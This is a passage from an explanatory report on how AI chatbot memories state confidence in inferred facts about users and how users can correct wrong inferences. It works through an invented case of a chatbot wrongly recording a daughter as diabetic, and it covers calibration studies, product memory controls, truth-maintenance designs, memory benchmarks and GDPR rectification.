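where p is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1, and y is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. A perfect system would score 0, and one that always answered 50% would score 0.25. The table works through five invented claims about the daughter.

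| Claim | Confidence | True? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a father with diabetes | 0.9 | Yes | 0.01 |
| Is planning a long flight | 0.9 | Yes | 0.01 |
| Has diabetes | 0.9 | No | 0.81 |
| Likes baking | 0.6 | Yes | 0.16 |
| Follows a low-sugar diet | 0.6 | No | 0.36 |
| Average | | | 0.27 |

One confident mistake accounts for 60% of the total error. If the system had given "Has diabetes" a confidence of 0.5, its score would have been 0.16.

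A system can also get a better Brier score without telling the user anything useful. Three of the five claims are true, so a system that gave every claim 0.6 would be perfectly calibrated on this list. It would score 0.24, which is better than 0.27, but its figures wouldn't help anyone find the two false claims. So a Brier score means little until it is compared with the score for giving every claim the same average figure.

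### Statements with a changing confidence

Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues (2025) tested confidence figures with people in *Creating General User Models from Computer Use*. Their General User Model (GUM) software reads emails or screenshots and writes statements about the person, each with a confidence figure. It draws the same kinds of conclusions from scattered evidence as a chatbot memory does, though it is not one itself.

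The software first has a language model explain what an email or screenshot suggests about the user. The model then writes a statement and rates its confidence from 1 to 10, and the software converts that rating to a figure between 0 and 1. If the screen shows a wedding invitation, "User is invited to friend's wedding" gets 1.0, while "User needs to buy or rent a suit for the wedding" gets 0.4, because the invitation doesn't mention a suit. The software keeps the explanation for each statement and a record of the observations behind it.

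When new evidence arrives, the software searches for similar statements and has the model rewrite the old and new ones together. In one example, the old statement is that the user periodically views ice cream recipes while writing. The new one is that the user sent such recipes to a colleague during a meeting. Each has a confidence of 6 out of 10. The model combines them into "User is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes," with a confidence of 10.

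This revision shows how over-inference can get worse as evidence builds up. Two recipe incidents make an interest in ice cream more likely, but the combined statement adds that the user is regularly distracted. This makes it a stronger claim than either of the originals, so it needs more evidence to reach the same confidence, yet the model gave it the maximum.

Shaikh and colleagues ran two studies. In one, 18 people each gave the software their last 200 emails and marked a sample of its statements as accurate or not. In the other, five people let it observe their screens for five days. The last column of the table shows the score a system would get if its confidence in every statement equalled the average accuracy.

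| Study | Accurate statements | GUM's Brier score | Score with one figure for everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails, 18 people | 76% | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Screens, 5 people | 79% | 0.28 | 0.17 |

Shaikh and colleagues describe GUM as well calibrated, but these scores give only weak support for that. The email score is barely better than the score from giving every statement the same confidence, and the difference is well within the margin of error of 0.03. The screen score is worse than giving every statement 50%. The first comparison is a little unfair to GUM, because a real system's average accuracy isn't known in advance. Still, giving every statement the same confidence, somewhere above 50%, could have scored about as well or better.

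The figures were more useful at the top of the scale. In the email study, people judged every statement that had a confidence of 10 to be accurate. Most of the error came from underconfidence, where the software gave low figures to statements that turned out to be true. Shaikh and colleagues prefer this to overconfidence, since an underconfident system adapts to the user more cautiously. But underconfidence could also teach people to ignore low figures, because if most claims marked 40% prove correct, a user has little reason to check the next one.

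Without the search for related evidence, the software revised only its most recent statements, and its Brier score in the email study worsened from 0.17 to 0.36. Accuracy barely changed, so the search mainly improved the confidence estimates.

A confidence figure can be high even when the software attributes a claim to the wrong person. In the email study, a participant had received a phishing email, and the software treated its contents as the participant's own interest, with what the participant called "a decently high confidence rating." However clear the email's contents were, they weren't evidence of anything about the participant. In the diabetes example, the March message is clear evidence of diabetes in the family, so a figure that reflects only how strongly the text suggests an illness will be high even if the software attributes the illness to the wrong person.

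The figures are also the model's own reports of how certain it is. GUM's designers asked the model for a number because they found its internal probabilities overconfident. Sun and colleagues' tests of self-checking suggest that models apply different standards to their own claims, so 80% from one model may not mean the same as 80% from another. If a company changes the model behind its chatbot, the figures for old memories could therefore stop being comparable with those for new ones. GUM used an open model from 2024. A current model might be better calibrated, but a developer would have to test it on claims about real users to find out.

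### Labels for stated and inferred claims

A chatbot can show uncertainty without numbers. The table shows how five kinds of indicator might look to the daughter in October, when the chatbot is about to advise her as a diabetic traveller.

| Indicator | What she might see | What she learns |
|---|---|---|
| Label | "Has diabetes (inferred)" | She never said it |
| Source link | Her March message about her father | Which message the claim rests on |
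| Number | "Has diabetes: 53%" | How likely the claim is, if the number is calibrated |
| Hedged wording | "If you have diabetes, keep your medicine with you" | That the chatbot is unsure |
| Question | "Is the metformin yours?" | What it is unsure about, before it relies on a guess |

A label is easy to understand because it describes where a claim came from rather than how likely it is. *MemBubble* (2026), a test of how memory affects the variety of a model's answers, includes a format in which the model must mark each memory as "direct" if the user stated it and "indirect" if the model inferred it. The model must also copy the supporting words exactly from the user's message, explain how they support the memory, and record whether the fact is long-term, short-term or past.

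This format separates some of the meanings that a single figure combines. A program could also check whether the copied words occur in the message, which would catch invented evidence but not every misleading quotation. If the daughter had written "Should my father take his metformin with food?", the words "take his metformin with food" would pass the check even though they omit that the question was about her father.

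The format still requires a confidence figure, but it must be 0.1, 0.5, 0.65, 0.8 or 0.95. Five levels are less likely than a full percentage scale to suggest precision that the model doesn't have. But the format alone doesn't show whether 65% of the claims marked 0.65 are true.

Two labels may also be too few. "User likes Nirvana," inferred from a request for similar bands, and an interest in ice cream, inferred from months of recipe searches, would both count as indirect. A third label for claims with no real support would separate reasonable inferences from wild guesses. Dash and colleagues used a more detailed five-point scale for ChatGPT's memories, but they applied it after ChatGPT had saved them, and they had to cut the users' text short in up to 14% of samples. A label added later can therefore describe a claim as unsupported because the checking program never received the evidence.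 Adding the label when the memory is first written is safer.

The system also has to keep the "inferred" label when it merges memories. Suppose it combines the stated fact "Father has diabetes" with the inferred attribute "Follows a low-sugar diet" into "Family manages diabetes through diet." Part of the merged sentence is still a guess, so the whole sentence should be labelled "inferred."

Some developers store different kinds of claims separately. *QUMem* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses three stores: one for events, such as joining a swimming club; one for preferences, such as swimming classes with a supportive atmosphere; and one for broader "insights," such as a tendency to choose low-pressure exercise. Each memory links back to the messages that support it, so the system can retrieve the event without the broader conclusion.

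With GPT-4o-mini, QUMem correctly answered 61.0% of the questions in PersonaMem, a test of personalisation, compared with 53.0% for mem0. The score covers the whole system, including a new way of searching, so it doesn't show how much the separate stores contributed. The stores also don't correspond exactly to stated and inferred claims, because a user can state a preference or a model can infer it from a few choices.

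*Hindsight is 20/20* (Latimer, Boschi and colleagues, 2025) describes Hindsight, a system meant to let users see "what the agent knows versus what it believes." It has separate stores for facts about the world, the assistant's own actions, its opinions, and summaries of people and things. Only the opinions have confidence figures, such as 0.85 for "Python is better for data science because of libraries like pandas." New evidence for an opinion raises its figure by a fixed step, evidence against it lowers the figure by the same step, and a contradiction lowers it by two steps.

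Hindsight gives confidence figures for the assistant's opinions but not for its summaries of people, where a personal chatbot needs them. A model writes these summaries by combining several facts. In the paper's example, the stored fact is that Alice works at Google on the AI team, while the summary calls her a software engineer specialising in machine learning. Other facts may support that summary, but the user cannot tell from it whether Alice said so. The confidence figures measure how firmly the assistant holds an opinion, and developers can make the assistant more trusting or more sceptical, so two assistants with the same evidence could report different confidence.

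Hindsight recalls information well, scoring 91.4% on LongMemEval, the collection of simulated chats, with Gemini 3 Pro writing the answers. But that score doesn't measure whether Hindsight's confidence figures are accurate, and Latimer and colleagues don't report how well those figures are calibrated.

Labels also have to affect what the chatbot does. Kwon found that some models acted on a confident memory even when it was tagged "unverified." Instead of relying on the model to notice the tag, a developer could have ordinary software hold back doubtful memories. *From Seeing to Acting* (2026) proposes a design for smart glasses in which unconfirmed inferences stay as "candidate" entries until the user confirms them or they meet a rule set for the task. The glasses record much more about a person than a chatbot does, so asking about every inference would be impractical. If a chatbot used this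 design, "Has diabetes" would be only a candidate in October, and the software could keep it out of the travel advice.

### What chatbots now show

A source link lets the user examine the evidence. *REMORA* (2026), a voice assistant that helps people remember things in daily life, answers a question about the user's past only if it can include a pointer to the stored evidence. This should prevent answers that have no evidence behind them. It is less effective against misattribution, because the false claim about the daughter's diabetes does have a real message behind it. She would have to open the message and notice that it was about her father.

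VentureBeat reported that OpenAI introduced sources for ChatGPT's personalised answers in May 2026, alongside GPT-5.5 Instant. A Sources button can appear below an answer and list the chats, memories or files that contributed to it. Users may also be able to mark a source as relevant or not relevant. OpenAI warns that the list may not include every factor that shaped the answer.

A link to the message behind a memory is more useful than a link to the memory itself. If the daughter opened Sources and found the March chat, she would see the question about her father. If she found only a saved memory reading "Has diabetes and takes metformin," she would know it was false but not where it came from.

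Google made a stronger promise for Gemini. Google's Woodward told users they "won't have to guess where an answer comes from," because Gemini would try to refer to or explain the information it used from connected apps. If it didn't, users could ask, but a model's explanation can't replace a record that the software keeps automatically.

PPC Land reported in January 2026 that Google's AI Mode, a chatbot-style version of its search engine, showed icons for Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search beside the text that drew on each one, and that users could tap them to open the email or photo. This placement shows which part of an answer relies on personal data, unlike a single list of sources below the answer.

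Gemini users can also check whether a memory affected an answer by using an option Google calls "Try without personalization," which writes the answer again without personal data. If the second version no longer mentions medicine in hand luggage, the advice probably came from something Gemini had remembered. But the daughter has to suspect a problem before she thinks of trying this, and two answers can also differ by chance.

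In November 2026, Google began adding a page that gathers what Gemini remembers in one place. *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that users can view, edit and delete the entries. The feature is officially for adults in the United States with a paid Google AI plan, though it also worked in a browser on a free account elsewhere. *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you* (Ellis, 2026) notes that it was previously hard to keep track of what Gemini remembered.

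When Claude visibly searches old chats, users know that the answer may draw on them, but the model can still misread what it finds.

OpenAI's help page doesn't mention a confidence figure or a label that separates stated facts from inferred ones. Woodward's announcement and Google's help page for Personal Intelligence don't mention them either, though both are older than Gemini's memory page. These companies have put more effort into showing where a memory came from than how likely it is to be true. Starting with sources seems reasonable, given how poorly tested the available confidence figures are, but it leaves users to work out which memories are guesses.

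### Hedged wording and questions

A chatbot can also express doubt in the answer itself, where users are more likely to notice it than on a settings page. The wording has to match the reason for the doubt. For example, if a chatbot has inferred from a question about metformin that a user has diabetes, it could say, "You asked about metformin in March, but I don't know whether it was for you." The user can then see what the chatbot knows and what it is missing, whereas "You may have diabetes" sounds like a medical opinion. To mention the earlier question, the chatbot needs a record of where the memory came from as well as a low confidence score.

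Hedging can hide a bad inference, since a system that added "may" to every claim would seldom be clearly wrong. When testing, a developer should remove the "may", check the claim against the facts, and record the stated uncertainty separately.

A chatbot can resolve an uncertain claim by asking the user about it, rather than showing how uncertain the claim is. One participant in Shaikh and colleagues' screen study suggested that the software ask about its low-confidence guesses. The software had assumed something about the participant's use of PowerPoint, and the participant would have preferred it to ask before making a suggestion.

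Low confidence alone is a poor reason to ask, however, because some mistakes hardly matter. A simple rule is to ask when

(1 − p) × harm > cost of asking

where p is the chance that the claim is true and harm is the cost of acting on it if it is false. Suppose that answering a question takes the daughter 15 seconds, and that acting on wrong travel advice would waste an hour. Even if the system puts her chance of having diabetes at 92%, the expected loss is nearly five minutes, so it should ask. If it is only 50% sure that she likes running socks, and a bad suggestion wastes 20 seconds, the expected loss is 10 seconds and it should simply make the suggestion. These figures are invented, and real harms are harder to put in minutes, but the rule explains why no single confidence threshold would suit every memory.

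The rule also limits how many questions the chatbot asks. A system can make hundreds of inferences about someone, and most of them would never affect an answer in which a mistake mattered. A chatbot that asked only when it was about to rely on a guess could leave those unconfirmed, though they would stay in its memory and might still influence other answers.

### How people respond to the indicators

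None of the user studies discussed so far tested whether a confidence indicator helps people find false memories. Shaikh and colleagues had participants judge whether statements were accurate, but didn't compare people who saw the confidence figures with people who didn't. The participant with the phishing email noticed that the claim was wrong and that it had a high confidence figure. One case can't show whether a lower figure would have made the error easier to spot, or whether a high one would have persuaded someone less sure of the facts.

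Cox and colleagues' flossing experiment comes closest to testing source display, but it measured how people felt about a chatbot that quoted or paraphrased them, not whether they caught mistakes. Every participant in Monteiro and colleagues' study had links to the source messages, so the study can't show how many errors they would have found without the links.

Experiments on AI answers to general questions would only partly fill this gap. Someone who asks a chatbot about a drug usually can't tell whether the answer is right, so a confidence figure gives them new information. The daughter already knows whether she has diabetes, but she doesn't know that the chatbot has recorded her as diabetic and is using this in its advice. For claims like this, showing her the memory and its source should help more than telling her the claim is 53% likely to be true. The figure is more useful to the software,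 which has to decide whether to use the memory or ask her.

Users may be less certain about claims about their character. They can't easily check whether they are "socially isolated" or "value convenience," so they may take a high confidence figure as evidence. Lee and colleagues found that people gave ready-made predictions about themselves more credit when they thought AI had produced them. A percentage could add to that effect even if a model had made it up.

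Researchers could test these indicators by adding known false claims to a list of a user's real memories. One group would see only the claims, while others would also see a label, a figure or a source link. The researchers should count both the false claims each group caught and the true ones it rejected, because an indicator that made people doubt everything would catch more false claims but also lead them to delete correct memories.

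## How users can correct a wrong inference, and what a correction reaches

When the daughter in the diabetes example finds "Has diabetes and takes metformin" in a chatbot's memory, she can edit the entry, delete it, tell the chatbot it is wrong or switch memory off. But by October the error may be in several places, including the stored entry, a summary and the chatbot's own travel advice. No single memory control in ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude reaches all of them.

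### What each control does

The table covers the main controls in the three products in late 2026. A control prevents an inference if it stops the system from making that inference, and hides an inference if the system keeps it but no longer uses it.

| Control | Effect on a wrong inference | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Editing the summary or an entry | Changes it | The chats it came from |
| Deleting an entry | Removes it | The chats it came from |
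| Correcting the chatbot in conversation | Changes it, if the system saves the correction | The chats, and perhaps related entries |
| "Don't mention this again" (ChatGPT) | Hides it | The inference and its source |
| Rating an answer | No stated effect | The inference and its source |
| Keeping a project's memory separate | Prevents it from spreading to other chats | Any error inside the project |
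| Using a temporary chat | Prevents new ones | All existing memories |
| Pausing memory | Hides it | All existing memories |
| Resetting memory | Removes it | Past chats |

Users have to find an inference before they can correct it. Anthropic promises the most visibility, telling users they can see "exactly what Claude remembers" in a list of topics. Press reports correctly say that ChatGPT's summary is incomplete. OpenAI states that the summary may leave out details that are less relevant, unsuitable for it, or from sources that ChatGPT doesn't display individually, but doesn't explain what makes a detail unsuitable.

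Gemini's summary sorts details into categories such as relationships and work. Keverenge reports that the summary also has a history of changes, which could help a user see when a false claim appeared. The entries aren't the user's own words, though. When Ellis told Gemini in Afrikaans that she had two cats, the summary recorded this in English.

All three companies also let users correct the chatbot in conversation. Anthropic says that such a change applies from the next conversation. In the golf example, Woodward suggests telling Gemini, "I don't like golf." A better correction might be "I was there to watch my son play," because it also explains how to interpret later photos. Neither correction will help if the system fails to save it, and a correction that the user makes in a chat with memory off can't update the store.

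Ratings are a poor way to correct a memory. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) says that the company uses feedback to improve its products, but it doesn't say that a rating changes what Gemini remembers about the person who gave it. If the daughter gave the travel advice a thumbs down, Google couldn't tell from the rating alone whether the claim about diabetes was false or just irrelevant. ChatGPT users can sometimes mark a source as not relevant, which is more specific than a rating but doesn't identify a false claim.

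### Projects and chats without memory

Projects can stop a memory from reaching unrelated conversations, but they don't always do so by default. In August 2026, Anthropic described each Claude project as having a separate memory. By November, Claude could also use a project's memory in chats outside projects, unless the user turned off "Use account memory" for that project. If the daughter asked about her father's metformin inside a project, the project would therefore no longer keep that information out of her other chats by default. ChatGPT's project-only setting blocks information from passing in either direction between a project and other chats.

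A temporary chat in ChatGPT does not add to memory, though the user can let it use existing memories. If the user later saves the chat, it becomes an ordinary chat and can shape future answers.

Claude users can turn memory off for one chat, but only before the first message. Claude then doesn't use its memories or save new ones, but it can still find that chat when it searches past conversations from another chat. An incognito chat avoids this because it stays out of the user's history. According to Anthropic's *Use incognito chats*, the company still keeps a copy for 30 days by default.

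As Google described it in March 2026, Gemini's switch for a single chat stopped Gemini from using past chats and connected apps in that chat, but Gemini could still use the chat to personalise later ones. A user who wanted to prevent that needed a temporary chat, which Google keeps for 72 hours.

If a ChatGPT user switches memory off for the whole account and later turns it on again, a wrong inference could return, because ChatGPT may create new memories from chats that are still in the history. Claude users can either pause memory, which keeps the existing entries, or reset it, which permanently deletes them. Claude won't add conversations held during a pause to its memory afterwards.

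### Why deleting one item may not be enough

The false claim about the daughter could survive in the March chat that the system misread, the stored entry, the summary, and conclusions that the system drew later, such as the October travel advice. That advice is now part of the chat history, so a system that reads old chats could treat its own mistake as evidence that the daughter has diabetes.

Deleting a chat may not remove a wrong inference drawn from it. OpenAI warns that a saved memory may remain after the user deletes the chat it came from, and Anthropic says that Claude's entries do remain. Claude's older design handled this better, because it removed deleted conversations from its summary within 24 hours. The newer design updates memories sooner, but users have to delete the entries themselves.

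Deleting the March chat could make the error harder to correct, because that would also remove the words "my father". The false entry, the dessert request and the travel advice for a diabetic would remain, and they seem consistent with one another.

If a user deletes only the stored entry, the system can still read the chat it came from and make the same mistake again. OpenAI therefore tells users who want to remove a fact to delete both the saved memory and the chat where they first shared it. They also have to remove the fact from the summary, other chats (including archived ones), files and connected apps.

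Connected apps make deletion even harder. In March 2026, Google told users who wanted to remove information to delete every Gemini chat containing it and disconnect the app it came from. If they did only one of these, Gemini might still use an old chat or find the information in the app again. Deleting an email or photo might not affect Gemini's answers for days.

According to OpenAI's help page, OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days. If a user stops ChatGPT from referring to past chats, OpenAI schedules what ChatGPT remembered from them for deletion within 30 days. For other deletions and updates, OpenAI says only that they can take time, so a user who sees an old claim the next day can't tell whether the deletion failed or hasn't finished. Some press reports have said that ChatGPT's summary can outlast a deleted chat by up to 30 days, but the help page doesn't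 give that figure for deleted chats.

Ellis tried to delete a fact from Gemini by typing, "Remove the fact that I have two cats." Gemini could no longer state how many cats she had, but it kept a record that she had changed something about cats. That record would be a flaw for someone who wanted to keep the subject private, but it could be useful to someone correcting an error, because it might stop the system from making the same inference again.

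### Working through a correction

Suppose the daughter replies to the travel advice with "That was my father." The table shows what the memory might contain by then and what the system should do with each entry.

| Entry | What it rests on | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Has diabetes and takes metformin | The March question | Replace with "Father has diabetes and takes metformin" |
| Follows a low-sugar diet | The May dessert request and the entry above | Withdraw, because the request alone is weak evidence |
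| Needs diabetic meals on flights | The two entries above | Withdraw |
| Is taking a fourteen-hour flight | The October question | Keep |

The system first has to work out what "that" refers to. The daughter probably means the March question, but she could mean that her father is the one flying. In that case the advice about medicine and meals was right, and the system was wrong only about who was travelling. It could check by asking, "So your father has diabetes, and you're the one flying?"

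It should then return to the March message and correct whose illness it describes. Deleting the entry would lose the record of the father's diabetes, which she may want the chatbot to know about when she next asks about his care. Users in Monteiro and colleagues' study similarly distinguished correcting false claims from restricting the use of true ones.

Next, the system has to find everything it concluded from the false entry. A search for metformin or her father might miss "Needs diabetic meals on flights", which mentions neither, so the system needs a record that this entry came from the claim that she has diabetes.

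The chatbot should also save the correction as a stated fact, "The metformin question in March was about her father," and link it to both messages. Otherwise, it could repeat the mistake the next time it summarises her chats. It shouldn't record that she doesn't have diabetes, because she hasn't said so. Her correction removes the reason for believing she has it, but someone whose father is diabetic may be diabetic too.

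### Truth maintenance

Computer scientists worked on this problem long before chatbots had memories. In 1979, Jon Doyle described a truth maintenance system, a program that records the reasons for each belief so that it can withdraw the belief when those reasons fail. Each belief is either "in," meaning that the program currently accepts it, or "out." A reason can require some beliefs to be in and others, which act as exceptions, to be out. The rule is

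belief is in = for at least one of its reasons, (all required beliefs are in) and (all exceptions are out)

A chatbot could accept "Has diabetes" as long as it accepts "asked about taking metformin" and does not accept "was asking for someone else". The daughter's correction makes it accept the second of these, so it stops accepting "Has diabetes". It also stops accepting "Needs diabetic meals on flights", which depended on that belief. It still accepts "Father has diabetes", which has a separate reason.

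If she had also told the chatbot that her own doctor had diagnosed her with diabetes, "Has diabetes" would have a second reason and would stay in after the correction. A belief can be out without being false, because the program may have no reason to accept it. The daughter's correction should work the same way.

*PACMI* (2026) applies Doyle's idea to the memories of AI systems. These memories are ordinary sentences without a list of reasons attached, so PACMI uses a language model to judge how new evidence relates to them. It gives each memory a degree of validity instead of labelling it in or out. In its tests, however, annotations supplied the links between older memories. The tests can therefore show how well a system revises memories when it has the right links, but not whether it can find those links itself.

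*A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026) warns that missing and mistaken links between memories both cause errors. If the system hasn't linked a user's airline meals to her diabetes, it will keep recommending them. If it has mistakenly linked her flight to her diabetes, it may discard the fact that she is travelling. The paper recommends letting users correct and delete links as well as memories. Few users would want to inspect hundreds of links, but a chatbot could show the handful that a correction affects.

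Recording reasons can also save work. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026) tested this with AI agents that use software tools. In the main test, consulting the recorded reasons was nearly as safe as checking everything again and needed 37% fewer checks. The method depends on recorded reasons, so it can't do much for a store full of old entries that lack them.

Koch and colleagues (2025) named their *Truth-Maintained Memory Agent* after the older idea, but their design addresses a different part of the problem. It checks information before storing it and puts disputed content in a separate "Flagged Bin," which could keep a doubtful claim about diabetes out of the main memory. If the claim passed the check, the system would still need to track which later conclusions depended on it.

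### How well memory systems handle changes

*MEME* (2026) tested whether memory systems carry a change through to related facts. If a user changes jobs, for example, the stored commute time may be wrong too, although the two facts have few words in common. None of the systems solved such problems with their default settings. Most had stored both the change and the rule connecting the facts, but they either failed to retrieve the change or didn't use it in the answer.

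The largest improvement came from having a strong model, Claude Opus 4.7, maintain the memory as files. It worked out the consequences when the change arrived and wrote the new values into the store. For the daughter's correction, this would mean withdrawing the airline meals immediately, instead of relying on the model to make the connection the next time she travelled.

*From Recall to Forgetting* (Uddin, Shubham and colleagues, 2026) tested longer histories in which users often changed or withdrew information. Its benchmark, Memora, has ten invented professionals, each with conversations covering a week, a month or three months. The three-month histories average 1,991 conversations per person, or about 22 a day, so the test is harsher than most people's use. They also average 1,171 changes to memory per person, of which 63% add information, 18% update it and 19% delete it.

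Each question has a list of facts that the answer should include and, where relevant, a list of outdated or withdrawn facts that it should leave out. The score is

score = max(0, P − λ × (1 − F))

where P is the share of the required facts that the answer includes, F is the share of the outdated facts that it leaves out, and λ is the number of outdated facts divided by the number of facts on both lists. Suppose that a question has three required facts and one outdated one. An answer that included all four would score 1 − 0.25 × 1 = 0.75. A fairly high score can therefore still include a claim that the user has withdrawn.

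The table gives average scores out of 100 for six memory packages, including mem0 and LangMem, and for four models that read as much of the history as would fit, without extra reasoning.

| Task | Memory packages, one week | Memory packages, three months | Models alone, one week | Models alone, three months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling information | 57 | 29 | 25 | 20 |
| Making recommendations | 53 | 40 | 48 | 50 |
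| Combining several facts | 18 | 5 | 6 | 4 |

Memory software helped most with recall, but its advantage shrank as the histories grew. Outdated information also became a larger part of the problem. In the one-week test, the memory packages earned an average total of 147 out of 300 points across the three tasks for including the right facts, then lost 18 of those points (12%) for using outdated ones. In the three-month test, they earned 103 points and lost 29 (29%).

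For the models alone, the average penalty for outdated facts fell from 32.6 to 17.8 points as the histories grew. Uddin and colleagues attribute this to the limited amount of text the models could read. Much of the longer history no longer fitted, so both old and current facts dropped out. A system can therefore make few outdated claims because it has forgotten almost everything.

Uddin and colleagues also examined 75 wrong answers from the best memory package for each task. In 16 of the 25 wrong recommendations, the package had failed to drop outdated information. One user had moved from non-fiction to contemporary fiction, but the package still recommended a historical biography. For the other two tasks, the main problem was that the packages retrieved only some of the facts they needed.

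Memora shows that withdrawn information often remains in memory software. GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, wrote the answers for all six packages, so current products may do better. Memora covers preferences, activities and goals but not relationships, so it does not test whether a system can correct a record that attributes a father's illness to his daughter.

### The right to rectification

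If a product's own controls fail, people in the European Union can make a legal request. Article 16 of the GDPR gives them the right to have a company correct their inaccurate personal data "without undue delay" and complete any that is incomplete. Google acknowledges that this can cover inaccurate personal data in Gemini's answers and lets users send a request from below an answer. "Has diabetes" should be a simple case, because it is a factual claim about the daughter that she can show is wrong. It is less clear whether the right covers every kind of inference. In *YS and Others* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice held that the legal analysis in an immigration file wasn't itself personal data, although the facts about the applicant were. In *Nowak* (2017), it took a broader view and held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers were personal data, since opinions and assessments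 can be information about a person. But it added that the candidate couldn't use the right to rectification to correct wrong answers after the exam, because accuracy depends on the purpose of the data, and the answers accurately recorded what the candidate knew. A company could similarly argue that "May Feel Work Pressure While Sick" accurately records what its model inferred. The user could reply that the company is using the inference to describe her, so its accuracy should depend on whether it is true of her.
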